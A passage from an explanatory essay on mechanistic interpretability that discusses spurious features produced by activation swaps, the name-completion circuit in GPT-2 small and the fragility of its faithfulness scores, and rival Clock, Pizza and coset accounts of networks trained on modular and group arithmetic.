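|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | −1 | is |
| Gender only | 3 | −1 | is |
| Number only | −3 | −1 | is |
| The diagonal between them | 0 | 2 | are |

The reading along the diagonal is the sum of the two coordinates divided by √2, so it is −4/√2 for "man" and 2/√2 for "woman". To raise it by 6/√2 without moving in any other direction, we have to add 3 to both coordinates. The map therefore turns a difference in gender into a change in number, and the verb becomes plural even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb's form.

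Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which changes the output. They regard the earlier illusions as a special case. In the copying network, the steering direction h₂ was inactive on every input, but here the model normally uses the steering direction to represent grammatical number. A real model may also use the discriminative direction, gender, to choose between "he" and "she". A value of 2 along the number direction might be normal for a plural subject, so a search for unusual activations could miss the problem.

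The diagonal swap needs only a rotation, but it works because the gender readings are far apart. If they were −0.5 and 0.5, the swap would raise the number reading only to −0.5, and the verb would probably stay singular. A general linear map can stretch the gender axis sixfold before the swap, which raises the number reading to 2. Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem for each class. With rotations, the gap between the two groups must be wide compared with the readings along the steering direction. With other linear maps, a narrow gap is enough if the readings within each group are close together. Restricting researchers to linear maps therefore avoids the theorem about unrestricted maps but does not rule out false features.

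### What happens without a swap

The absurd algorithm is obviously flawed because it predicts "the woman next to the counter are" when nobody intervenes, while the model predicts "is". The algorithm also predicts a plural verb when we swap between two feminine subjects, but the model keeps the singular.

For swaps within a group, the proofs by Sutter and colleagues show only that the model stays on the same side of the boundary between the two outputs. That matches the algorithm only if the model's ordinary answers already match it, a condition the paper does not list. In their agreement experiment, they trained the map so that swaps between subjects of the same gender would leave the model's preference unchanged, whatever the algorithm predicted. They acknowledge that the model does not solve this task in normal operation.

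The agreement example shows that a linear map can make gender control the verb under intervention, but not that the model implements the whole algorithm. Checking the model's ordinary answers exposes the false claim, as it did for the untrained Pythia models. The addition experiment is more worrying because the model already gives the right answers.

### The two experiments

Both experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the whole layer and then applied a reversible linear map to two of the new coordinates. The researchers swapped one of those two coordinates.

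In the agreement test on a Pythia model with a billion weights, the more flexible maps made the subject's gender strongly affect the model's preference between singular and plural verbs in new sentences. Pure rotations did so less consistently. The result was similar in Qwen2-1.5b. The best of the more flexible maps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, both kinds of map did about equally well, multiplying the odds by roughly 12, so the extra flexibility may not always be necessary.

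For addition, Sutter and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit sums right. The proposed algorithm, which comes from a benchmark for interpretability methods, is the one taught in schools. It adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, and includes the carry when it adds the tens. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. If we swap in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, the answer should fall to 81. Earlier researchers had found no rotation that achieved this. With the more flexible maps, the swaps worked on sums that Sutter and colleagues had not used in training.

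Sutter and colleagues tested whether the same method could make the carry do something senseless in Llama. They trained maps so that swapping the carry would change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, and every map was at least 96.6 per cent accurate. Carrying a one should change a sum by 10, not by any of these amounts. Because the method succeeded with them too, its success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses this feature to carry.

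They also removed the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and let the model finish the sum. Accuracy fell to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.1 per cent when they removed random planes. Llama therefore hardly needs the plane, but this control isn't conclusive by itself, because other parts of a language model sometimes compensate for a part that has been removed.

As a third control, the researchers moved the activations to many points in the plane and recorded how the output changed. For genuine number agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the two false features, both groups of inputs lay in the region where the output stays the same. The groups were separated along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other.

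Testing on new material did not expose the false features. In another experiment, a map made the topic of a short review determine whether Llama called it positive or negative. When the researchers swapped between food and entertainment, the odds of the intended label rose 37-fold on average, although none of the nouns and adjectives had appeared in training. Testing on new names had distinguished a trained Pythia model from an untrained one, but a direction that separates food from entertainment also applies to new words.

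These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama. Sutter and colleagues note that the model might store one non-linearly, in which case these maps would not find it.

### An effect under intervention and use in normal operation

Swapping activations along a direction can change a network's output even if the network does not use that direction to produce its ordinary outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy measures only the effect of the swap. Calling such a feature spurious assumes there is a fact about what the network uses when nobody intervenes.

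With the added gender neuron, there clearly is such a fact. We can set the neuron to any value and every output stays the same, whatever anyone thinks or wants. In a trained model the fact is harder to state. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a combination of two "causally independent" directions, and they say openly that they use this term informally. They offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient for independence, though not necessary:

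- The directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, so a competent model should process them separately.
- Moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output.

The condition about the data describes what a competent model should do, but a particular model may do something else. If the training text mentioned women mostly in groups, a model might really use gender to guess number. The condition also doesn't settle the case of addition, because the carry and the tens digit are obviously related. The condition about the boundary is better because it concerns the network itself and researchers can test it, but it covers only what happens after the layer in question. An earlier layer might already have used gender to set the number reading. To find out, we would have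 to compare the readings for "man" and "woman".

A defender of observer-relativity could reply that we decide which inputs count as "normal operation", and an engineer who routinely steers a model by editing its activations might include the edited states. We also decide which components count as units. The diagonal works well for someone who only wants to control the verb, and nothing about the model makes explanation a better aim than control. Even Sutter and colleagues treat being parasitic as a relation among an algorithm, a network and a map, not as a property of the network alone.

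Most of this is right, but it shows only that we choose the terms of the claim, just as we choose a reference frame for a speed. Once we specify ordinary English sentences and no editing, the claim that the added neuron makes no difference to the verb is true in any coordinates.

The copying network is a better case for the defender. On one description, nothing passes from h₁ and h₂ to the output; on the other, two copies of x pass through and cancel. Both imply that these two neurons together contribute nothing on any input, and that a swap along the diagonal changes the output to 5. No experiment on the network favours either description, so the choice is ours. But we can test the claim about Llama's carry. If the model relied on that plane to carry the one, removing it should have caused errors in many of the sums that need a carry, unless some other part took over.

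## A language-model circuit and the analyst's choices

The claim about Llama's carry became testable once we specified the inputs and the plane to remove. Claims about whole circuits require many more such decisions, and researchers have studied the effects of those decisions most closely in one circuit of GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed this circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to explain how the model completes a sentence with the right name. GPT-2 small was already far smaller than the leading models at the time, so the circuit now matters mainly as the historical example on which others built their tests.

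### From a repeated name to the output

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. The circuit contains 26 of them, in seven classes:

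| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Look from the second "John" back to the first |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to look from the second "John" to "went", which also locates the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
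| Name movers | 3 | Look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if someone disables the name movers |

The team worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's activations with those from a sentence with three different names, but only along one route to a later part of the model, and measured how much the preference for the right name fell. They measured this preference by the logit difference, which is the score (logit) the model gives "Mary" as the next word minus the score it gives "John". The difference averages 3.56 in the full model.

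One experiment tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those they produce when the first two names are swapped, the difference fell to −0.99, meaning the model scored "John" higher. When the outputs also indicated the wrong name, it fell to −3.16. The heads therefore seem to transmit both the position of the repeated name and its identity, with position mattering more.

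### Three scores for the circuit

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. The first, faithfulness, measures how well the circuit does the task when researchers disable every head outside it. The circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

The second, completeness, requires the circuit and the full model to behave similarly when researchers remove the same heads from both. The 26 heads form about 67 million sets, so the team could test only a sample. The gap between the circuit and the model was small for random sets and for whole classes, but a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. The circuit must therefore leave out something important. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what was missing.

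The third, minimality, requires every head to matter in some situation. For each head, the team found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing this head too changed the difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. This threshold is low, and two of the backup heads only just met it.

Faithfulness alone can favour the wrong circuit. A circuit of thirteen heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the circuit of 26 heads missed it by 0.46. The smaller circuit was closer even though it left out the negative heads, which clearly affect the output. Removing heads can also understate their importance. Disabling all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over.

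The circuit also omits the model's other main components, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. The team left these blocks running while testing the circuit. When they disabled all but the first, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. So the circuit of 26 heads describes how heads move information between words, assuming the rest of the model works normally.

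### How the score moves

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that researchers make when they disable parts of a model. Among seven earlier studies, no two had made all six in the same way. Miller and colleagues then varied the choices behind the 87 per cent, along with the prompts and the arithmetic:

| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Alternative | Effect on the faithfulness score |
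|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Fifteen sentence templates, with the giver named first or second | Only sentences that name the giver first | Higher than for sentences that name the giver second |
| Replacement activations | Average over sentences with three different names | Activations from a single such sentence | Lower |
| Sentences in that average | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| What to cut | Whole heads (nodes) | Connections between components (edges) | Much higher |
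| Where to cut | At particular words | At every word | Lower |
| Order of the arithmetic | Average the differences, then take a percentage | Take a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

It matters whether we average before or after taking percentages, because some percentages are enormous. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 0.5. If we average the margins first, the circuit recovers 85 per cent. If we take percentages first, we get 75 and 500 per cent, which average about 288. On some real sentences, Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences.

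The analyst also chooses how to measure success. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, but it gives the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on the task. Different prompts or a stricter scoring rule might explain why this is lower than 99.3 per cent.

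Finally, the analyst has to decide how large an effect a head must have to belong to the circuit. Wang and colleagues used a threshold of 2 per cent for the backup name movers. They call this threshold arbitrary, but say that the exact choice of these heads makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

### A construct or several questions

One reading of these results is that the analyst constructs the circuit, since other reasonable choices would have produced a different one. Another is that each choice defines a separate question with a definite answer, just as a passenger has a definite speed in each reference frame.

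Miller and colleagues' best evidence for the second reading comes from a tiny transformer that a tool called Tracr had compiled from a written program, so they knew its algorithm. At each position in a string of letters, the program outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection in the network carries only the letters' positions, which are the same for every string. Replacing its activations with those from another string therefore changes nothing, and by this test the connection is not part of the circuit. But if we set the activations to zero, the network loses the positions and fails, which would make the connection part of the circuit.

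Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic search methods could not fully recover the circuit for this program. The methods replaced activations with those from other inputs, or approximated doing so, but the answer key was based on replacing them with zeros. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to test connections and used an answer key based on the same kind of replacement the methods used. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

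The same distinction applies to GPT-2. Averages over sentences with three names keep whatever those sentences have in common, including the information that a name should come next, while zeros remove that information too. A circuit found with averages therefore explains how the model chooses which name comes next, while a circuit found with zeros also has to explain why the model outputs a name at all.

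Replacement activations can also introduce false information. In one task, a model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When all its activations were replaced with averages, it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they were replaced with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right.

Other rows of the table fit this reading less well. Adding sentences to the average probably gives a better estimate of the same quantity. Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its connections but tested it by disabling whole heads. When Miller and colleagues cut connections at the specified words, which matches the original hypothesis best, the median score was well over 100 per cent. The circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did, which suggests that it leaves out something that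 normally reduces that advantage. This is a fault in the hypothesis, and such a fault would be hard to find if the circuit were purely a construct.

The threshold best supports the construct reading. The size of a head's effect is a fact once we specify the test, but nothing in the network sets the circuit's boundary at 2 per cent.

### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits with statistical thresholds fixed in advance. Two circuits from compiled programs passed all three of their strict tests. The name-completion circuit failed all three:

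- On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to perform better, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
- After researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

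The first test is so strict that a circuit recovering 99 per cent of the logit difference on every prompt would fail it, because the full model would always do better. The third failure is more informative. The team could delete about 20 per cent of the circuit's connections with little loss of faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuit with 100 random circuits from the same model. The circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's connections. A random circuit of that size usually lacks some of the connections in the analysts' circuit, so at least some of those connections must be important. This result is difficult to explain if the analysts merely imposed the circuit on the model.

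Another comparison depended on which replacement activations were used. When Shi and colleagues took them from prompts with a few key words changed, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

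Researchers now often find circuits with automatic methods, which estimate the importance of every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the results are in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2. They repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the prompts, on paraphrased prompts, and with different settings. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number of distinct connections across both, so two circuits that share three of nine connections have an overlap of 0.33. Small changes to the prompts or the settings produced very different circuits.

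They traced part of this instability to the model. For each prompt in the name-completion task, they computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small and found that these effects varied greatly between prompts. They conclude that a component's causal effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property".

That conclusion is too strong, because Méloux and colleagues also say that we can compute the effect exactly once we fix the prompt and the replacement. If a connection has an effect of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, both numbers are facts about the model. The variation is evidence against the assumption that one circuit explains the model's behaviour on every prompt in a task. Researchers choose which prompts to group as a task, and the model may not process them all in the same way.

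Another part of the instability comes from the fast methods, which only approximate the exact effects. This supports the view that circuit explanations describe objective facts, since an approximation can be inaccurate only if there is a correct value.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to make circuits more stable. They randomly delete some of the prompts, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if the search selects it in a large enough share of the runs. If p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share required, then no set of up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions can remove a certified component, where

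r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean we round down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, their default for image networks, r is 1. The guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. Other settings give a larger r.

On the name-completion task, the certified circuit needed 12.9 per cent of the model's connections to reach perfect accuracy, while the circuit from an ordinary search needed 30 per cent. For prompts from a shifted distribution, the best certified circuit needed 48.7 per cent. The circuit's size therefore depends on the prompts it has to handle, even when the procedure that finds it is stable.

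Anani and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish their claim that certified circuits provably reflect the concept rather than artefacts of the dataset. If every prompt contained the word "gave", the search could select a component that responds to "gave" in every run, and the certificate would cover it. Their accuracy measure for image networks has a different weakness, because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94 per cent accurate while the full network was only 7 per cent accurate, so the circuits do not reproduce the full network's behaviour there.

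### Random networks as controls

Shi and colleagues drew all their random circuits from a trained model. Comparing a circuit with these can test whether it stands out from other parts of that model, but not whether the method would also produce an impressive result on an untrained model. Flexible alignment maps failed this kind of control when they fitted an algorithm to untrained Pythia models.

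A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers often score the features automatically by having another language model describe each one and checking how well the description predicts when the feature is active. According to Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, these scores do not distinguish trained models from models with random weights.

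The descriptions could still be true. A random network receives ordinary text, so one of its features may well respond to the word "Mary". But a high score is then no evidence that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. This problem remains even if analysts who make different choices are asking different questions, because a score that is the same whether or not a model has learned anything doesn't measure what the model learned.

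*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such failures are harder to fix than the brain-scan result behind its title. A standard correction for the large number of comparisons was enough to fix that result, but interpretability researchers also have to deal with the fact that more than one explanation can fit the same behavior.

A random-network control for the name-completion circuit would require a different faithfulness score. The usual percentage divides by the full model's average logit difference, which should be close to zero in a model with random weights because such a model does not systematically favour either name. A tiny change in the circuit's output could then move the score from far below zero to far above 100 per cent. Researchers would have to compare the outputs of the circuit and the model directly, and check whether a circuit of the same size matches the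 random model as well as the original circuit matches the trained one.

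## Modular addition: testing rival accounts of one network

The circuit in GPT-2 small leaves out something that nobody has identified, and nobody can run the model on every possible sentence to look for it. Networks that do modular addition are small enough to run on every possible input. To add two numbers modulo 12, we add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1, as on a clock face.

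Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo the prime 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network saw 30 per cent of them in training. It soon got those right but failed on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking". Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to add angles.

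### Adding angles on several circles

We can do the same by hand for 5 + 4 modulo 7. We place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2, the remainder when we divide 9 by 7.

The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, which it can combine using a standard identity:

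cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 5 and 4, this gives (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. To read off the answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

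With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 for a confident choice. The network therefore uses several circles. On each one, the next number is a different number of steps round, and this number of steps is the circle's frequency. For a candidate c, the total score is a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the frequencies k. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.59.

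### The evidence for angles

The weights that encode the inputs had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 available frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these. The small number matters because we can write any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves, so just finding waves in the weights would mean little.

The weights that turn neuron activations into scores used almost entirely ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The cosine or sine of the summed angle explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the activations along these directions. Most individual neurons also specialised in a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula using only one frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance.

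Nanda and colleagues then removed the ten directions from the activations, and the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give 4.73. When they instead removed all the other frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent. This was a tiny fall in absolute terms, since the loss was already almost zero, but it shows that the network didn't depend on those frequencies.

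The explanation also led to two measures of progress during training. One is the loss after keeping only the five frequencies in the scores, and the other is the loss on the training examples after removing those five. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it came to depend on them, although its performance on new sums hardly changed. It then lost what it had memorised, and its performance on new sums rose sharply.

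The early network serves as a control because the angle explanation is false of it, even though it already gets its training examples right. However, the team chose the five frequencies by looking at the finished network, so they could not have used the measures to predict what the network would learn.

The evidence is strongest for the network's last step, in which it compares the sum with each candidate answer, and weaker for the step before, in which it combines two separate angles. Nanda and colleagues attributed that earlier step to the attention heads and neurons together, and later researchers disagreed about how it happens.

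### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure of adding angles the Clock and describes another one, the Pizza. The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle but takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre, and that of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to identify which line a midpoint is on. The procedure is called the Pizza because these lines divide the disc into slices.

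The Clock has to multiply values that come from the two inputs. For the Pizza, absolute values are enough, and a layer with ReLU can easily compute those. But the Pizza has difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for a candidate c therefore has an extra factor, which shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides:

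- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between successive numbers. A network can compensate for the weak cases by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both inputs equally. Both networks gave the right answers, but they differed on two measurements:

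| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the two inputs' positions. The Pizza uses only their midpoint, so moving either input has the same effect, but in the Clock the effect of moving one input depends on where the other is. Distance irrelevance is low when the correct answer's score depends mostly on how far apart the inputs are, as it does in the Pizza.

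The team also isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the resulting scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. If the team had tested only the Clock formula, 75 per cent might have seemed like reasonable support for it.

So the Clock was the wrong explanation for that network, and the team could show this without disagreeing about what "Clock" meant. They still accepted the Clock for the network with ordinary attention. The type of attention did not by itself determine which procedure a network used, because a much wider network with ordinary attention scored as a Pizza. Other networks seemed to combine the two procedures.

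Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these.

### Whether they are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when we divide it by 7, and 10 when we divide it by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, but only 10 is on both lists.

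We can't split a prime such as 59 into factors like this. But each frequency picks out a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and a few of these groups together are enough to identify the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed that pattern. When the modulus was 66, which has factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that match its exact divisions.

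McCracken and colleagues also found that a neuron in the first layer receives the sum of two waves, each depending on a different input. They fitted the values before ReLU, while Nanda and colleagues, whose formula for the neurons multiplies waves together, fitted them afterwards. The two results need not conflict, because applying ReLU to the sum can produce those products.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and grouped the neurons by frequency. If the Clock account were right, the values entering each group would place all pairs with the same sum at the same point on a circle. In both networks, the values instead filled a disc, as they would if the network had added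 the two positions. They found the same pattern in hundreds of networks they trained themselves.

This is good evidence against a pure Clock, but the two kinds of network are not identical. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the earlier measurements, the statistical distance between the two designs' results (where 0 means no difference) was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. They also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond partly to the sum itself, as the Clock requires. Their theorem that the Clock can't occur assumes that no neuron does this. A more cautious conclusion would be that these networks mostly add positions, and that ordinary attention contributes a little multiplication.

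We can measure how much multiplication the network does, but whether that makes a second algorithm depends on how much detail we include in "algorithm". McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of a search program that store their data differently. Sun and Toneva avoid the word "algorithm" for a similar reason and use "interpretation" instead.

But a common description can also be too general. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all their networks compute the same map from two positions on a circle to the position of the sum. That map is modular addition expressed in angles. The description excludes networks that don't use circles, but it leaves out how the others compute the answer. Someone who wants to know which pairs a network is least confident about needs the factor that distinguishes the Pizza.

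Researchers have not settled on one account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends this work to multiplication, describes the Pizza as an alternative algorithm and also cites the unified account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still reports that the standard network uses the Clock. Researchers agree more about the circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies.

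### Reordering five objects

A similar dispute arose over group multiplication. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the one reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Modular addition is a simpler case, in which the operations are rotations.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the account of modular addition to other groups. Its algorithm represents each operation by a matrix, a square table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. Matrix systems that can't be split into smaller systems are called irreducible representations. For modular addition, these are the circles with their frequencies.

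Dashiell Stander and colleagues disagreed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). A coset is a particular kind of subset of a group, such as the set of all reorderings that move the third object to first place. Suppose the first reordering moves the third object to fifth place and the second moves whatever is in fifth place to first. We then know that the combined reordering moves the third object to first place, without knowing anything about the other objects. With enough facts of this kind, a network could identify the whole reordering without multiplying matrices. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team trained networks under the same conditions as Chughtai's and found circuits based on cosets, which refuted the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal.

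The two accounts are hard to tell apart by looking at weights, because they use closely related quantities. We can write a reordering of five objects as a table of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in row one, column three if the third object goes to first place. Each entry records whether the reordering belongs to a certain coset. The whole table, once we split off a constant part, is also a matrix of the kind that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. We should therefore expect weights that match such a representation on either account. The coset account also predicts that a neuron responds the same way to every member of a coset.

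Later work has not removed the ambiguity. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, in an idealised form of training, each neuron settles on one irreducible representation. This explains why the representations appear, but a neuron that settles on one can still track cosets. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the matrix algorithm has been proved correct, but the claim that trained networks use it rests on empirical evidence. The representations a network uses also vary with its random starting weights.

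McCracken and colleagues favor the coset account. They conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only modular addition themselves.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a different test in 2024. They judge an explanation by how much it helps us prove that the network is accurate. We can prove how accurate Nanda and colleagues' network is without understanding it, by running it on all 12,769 inputs and computing about 1.4 million scores. A good explanation should give us a shorter proof of a lower bound on accuracy that is nearly as high.

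The formula for adding angles shows how this works. If the formula were exact, the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one would depend only on the distance between the two answers, not on the inputs. Because the cosine is symmetrical, there are 56 distances to check. With five equally weighted frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.59, so the smallest gap is 2.41. The network's real scores differ somewhat from the formula. If we could prove that no score is off by more than 1.2, the right answer would always score highest, because two such errors add up to less than 2.41. We could then prove that the network is 100 per cent accurate by calculating 56 sums of five cosines, in addition to the work of proving the limit on the errors.

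Bounding the largest error is the main difficulty. Nanda and colleagues found that a formula of this kind explains 95 per cent of the variance in the scores, but this is an average, and a few scores could still be far off. Checking every score would require running all the inputs, which we are trying to avoid. We have to derive the bound from the weights instead, and small uncertainties can add up from one step to the next until the bound is useless.

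A false explanation would usually fail this test. For the network with fixed attention, the Clock formula doesn't explain a quarter of the variance in each circle's scores, so its errors would probably be too large for a useful bound. The Pizza formula should do better, but its proof would be longer because the gap also depends on the distance between the inputs. Wilson Wu, Gross and others applied the approach to group multiplication in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024).

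The test improves on interchange intervention accuracy by penalizing explanations that rely on contorted maps, which take longer to describe and check. It does not guarantee a single best explanation, because two explanations could lead to equally short proofs, and the length of a proof depends partly on which steps we allow and how we count them.

### What the corrections support

Some of these explanations failed, which would be hard to understand if they were only readings that researchers imposed. If the network with fixed attention had used the Clock, its scores wouldn't have depended on the distance between the inputs. They did, and Zhong and colleagues looked for another procedure instead of reinterpreting the network to fit the Clock. A similar mismatch then cast doubt on the claim that ordinary attention produces a pure Clock. But the finding that these networks place numbers on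 circles and score candidates by cosines has survived.

A defender of observer-relativity could reply that researchers looked for circles because they already knew trigonometry. How we describe the numbers does affect what we see. Earlier researchers who trained transformers on modular multiplication reported that the weights used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* relates multiplication to the discrete logarithm, which amounts to reordering the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Counting from zero, 2 is at position two and 6 is at position three. Their product is 12, which leaves 5 when divided by 7, and 5 is at position five, the sum of the two positions. In this order, multiplication becomes addition, and a pattern of a few frequencies can appear.

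Our choice of order couldn't make the weights simple. The discrete logarithm is also fixed before anyone looks at the network, apart from the choice of which number's powers to list, so it is much less flexible than the alignment maps that fitted algorithms to untrained models. Knowing the mathematics helped researchers think of the right hypothesis. Thinking of one would be much harder for a task that nobody knows how to do by hand.

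Results from small networks may also not carry over to language models, even for the same kind of sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 adds hours, days and months. The small networks add modulo a number in one step, but Llama first does ordinary addition in base 10 and then converts the result. To find the month five months after October, it would in effect calculate 10 + 5 = 15 and then convert 15 to March. Llama does use waves of several frequencies for the addition, which the study traced to 28 neurons. Because the Clock also uses such waves, someone who found them in Llama might wrongly assume that it used the Clock for months.

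## Predicting behaviour on new inputs

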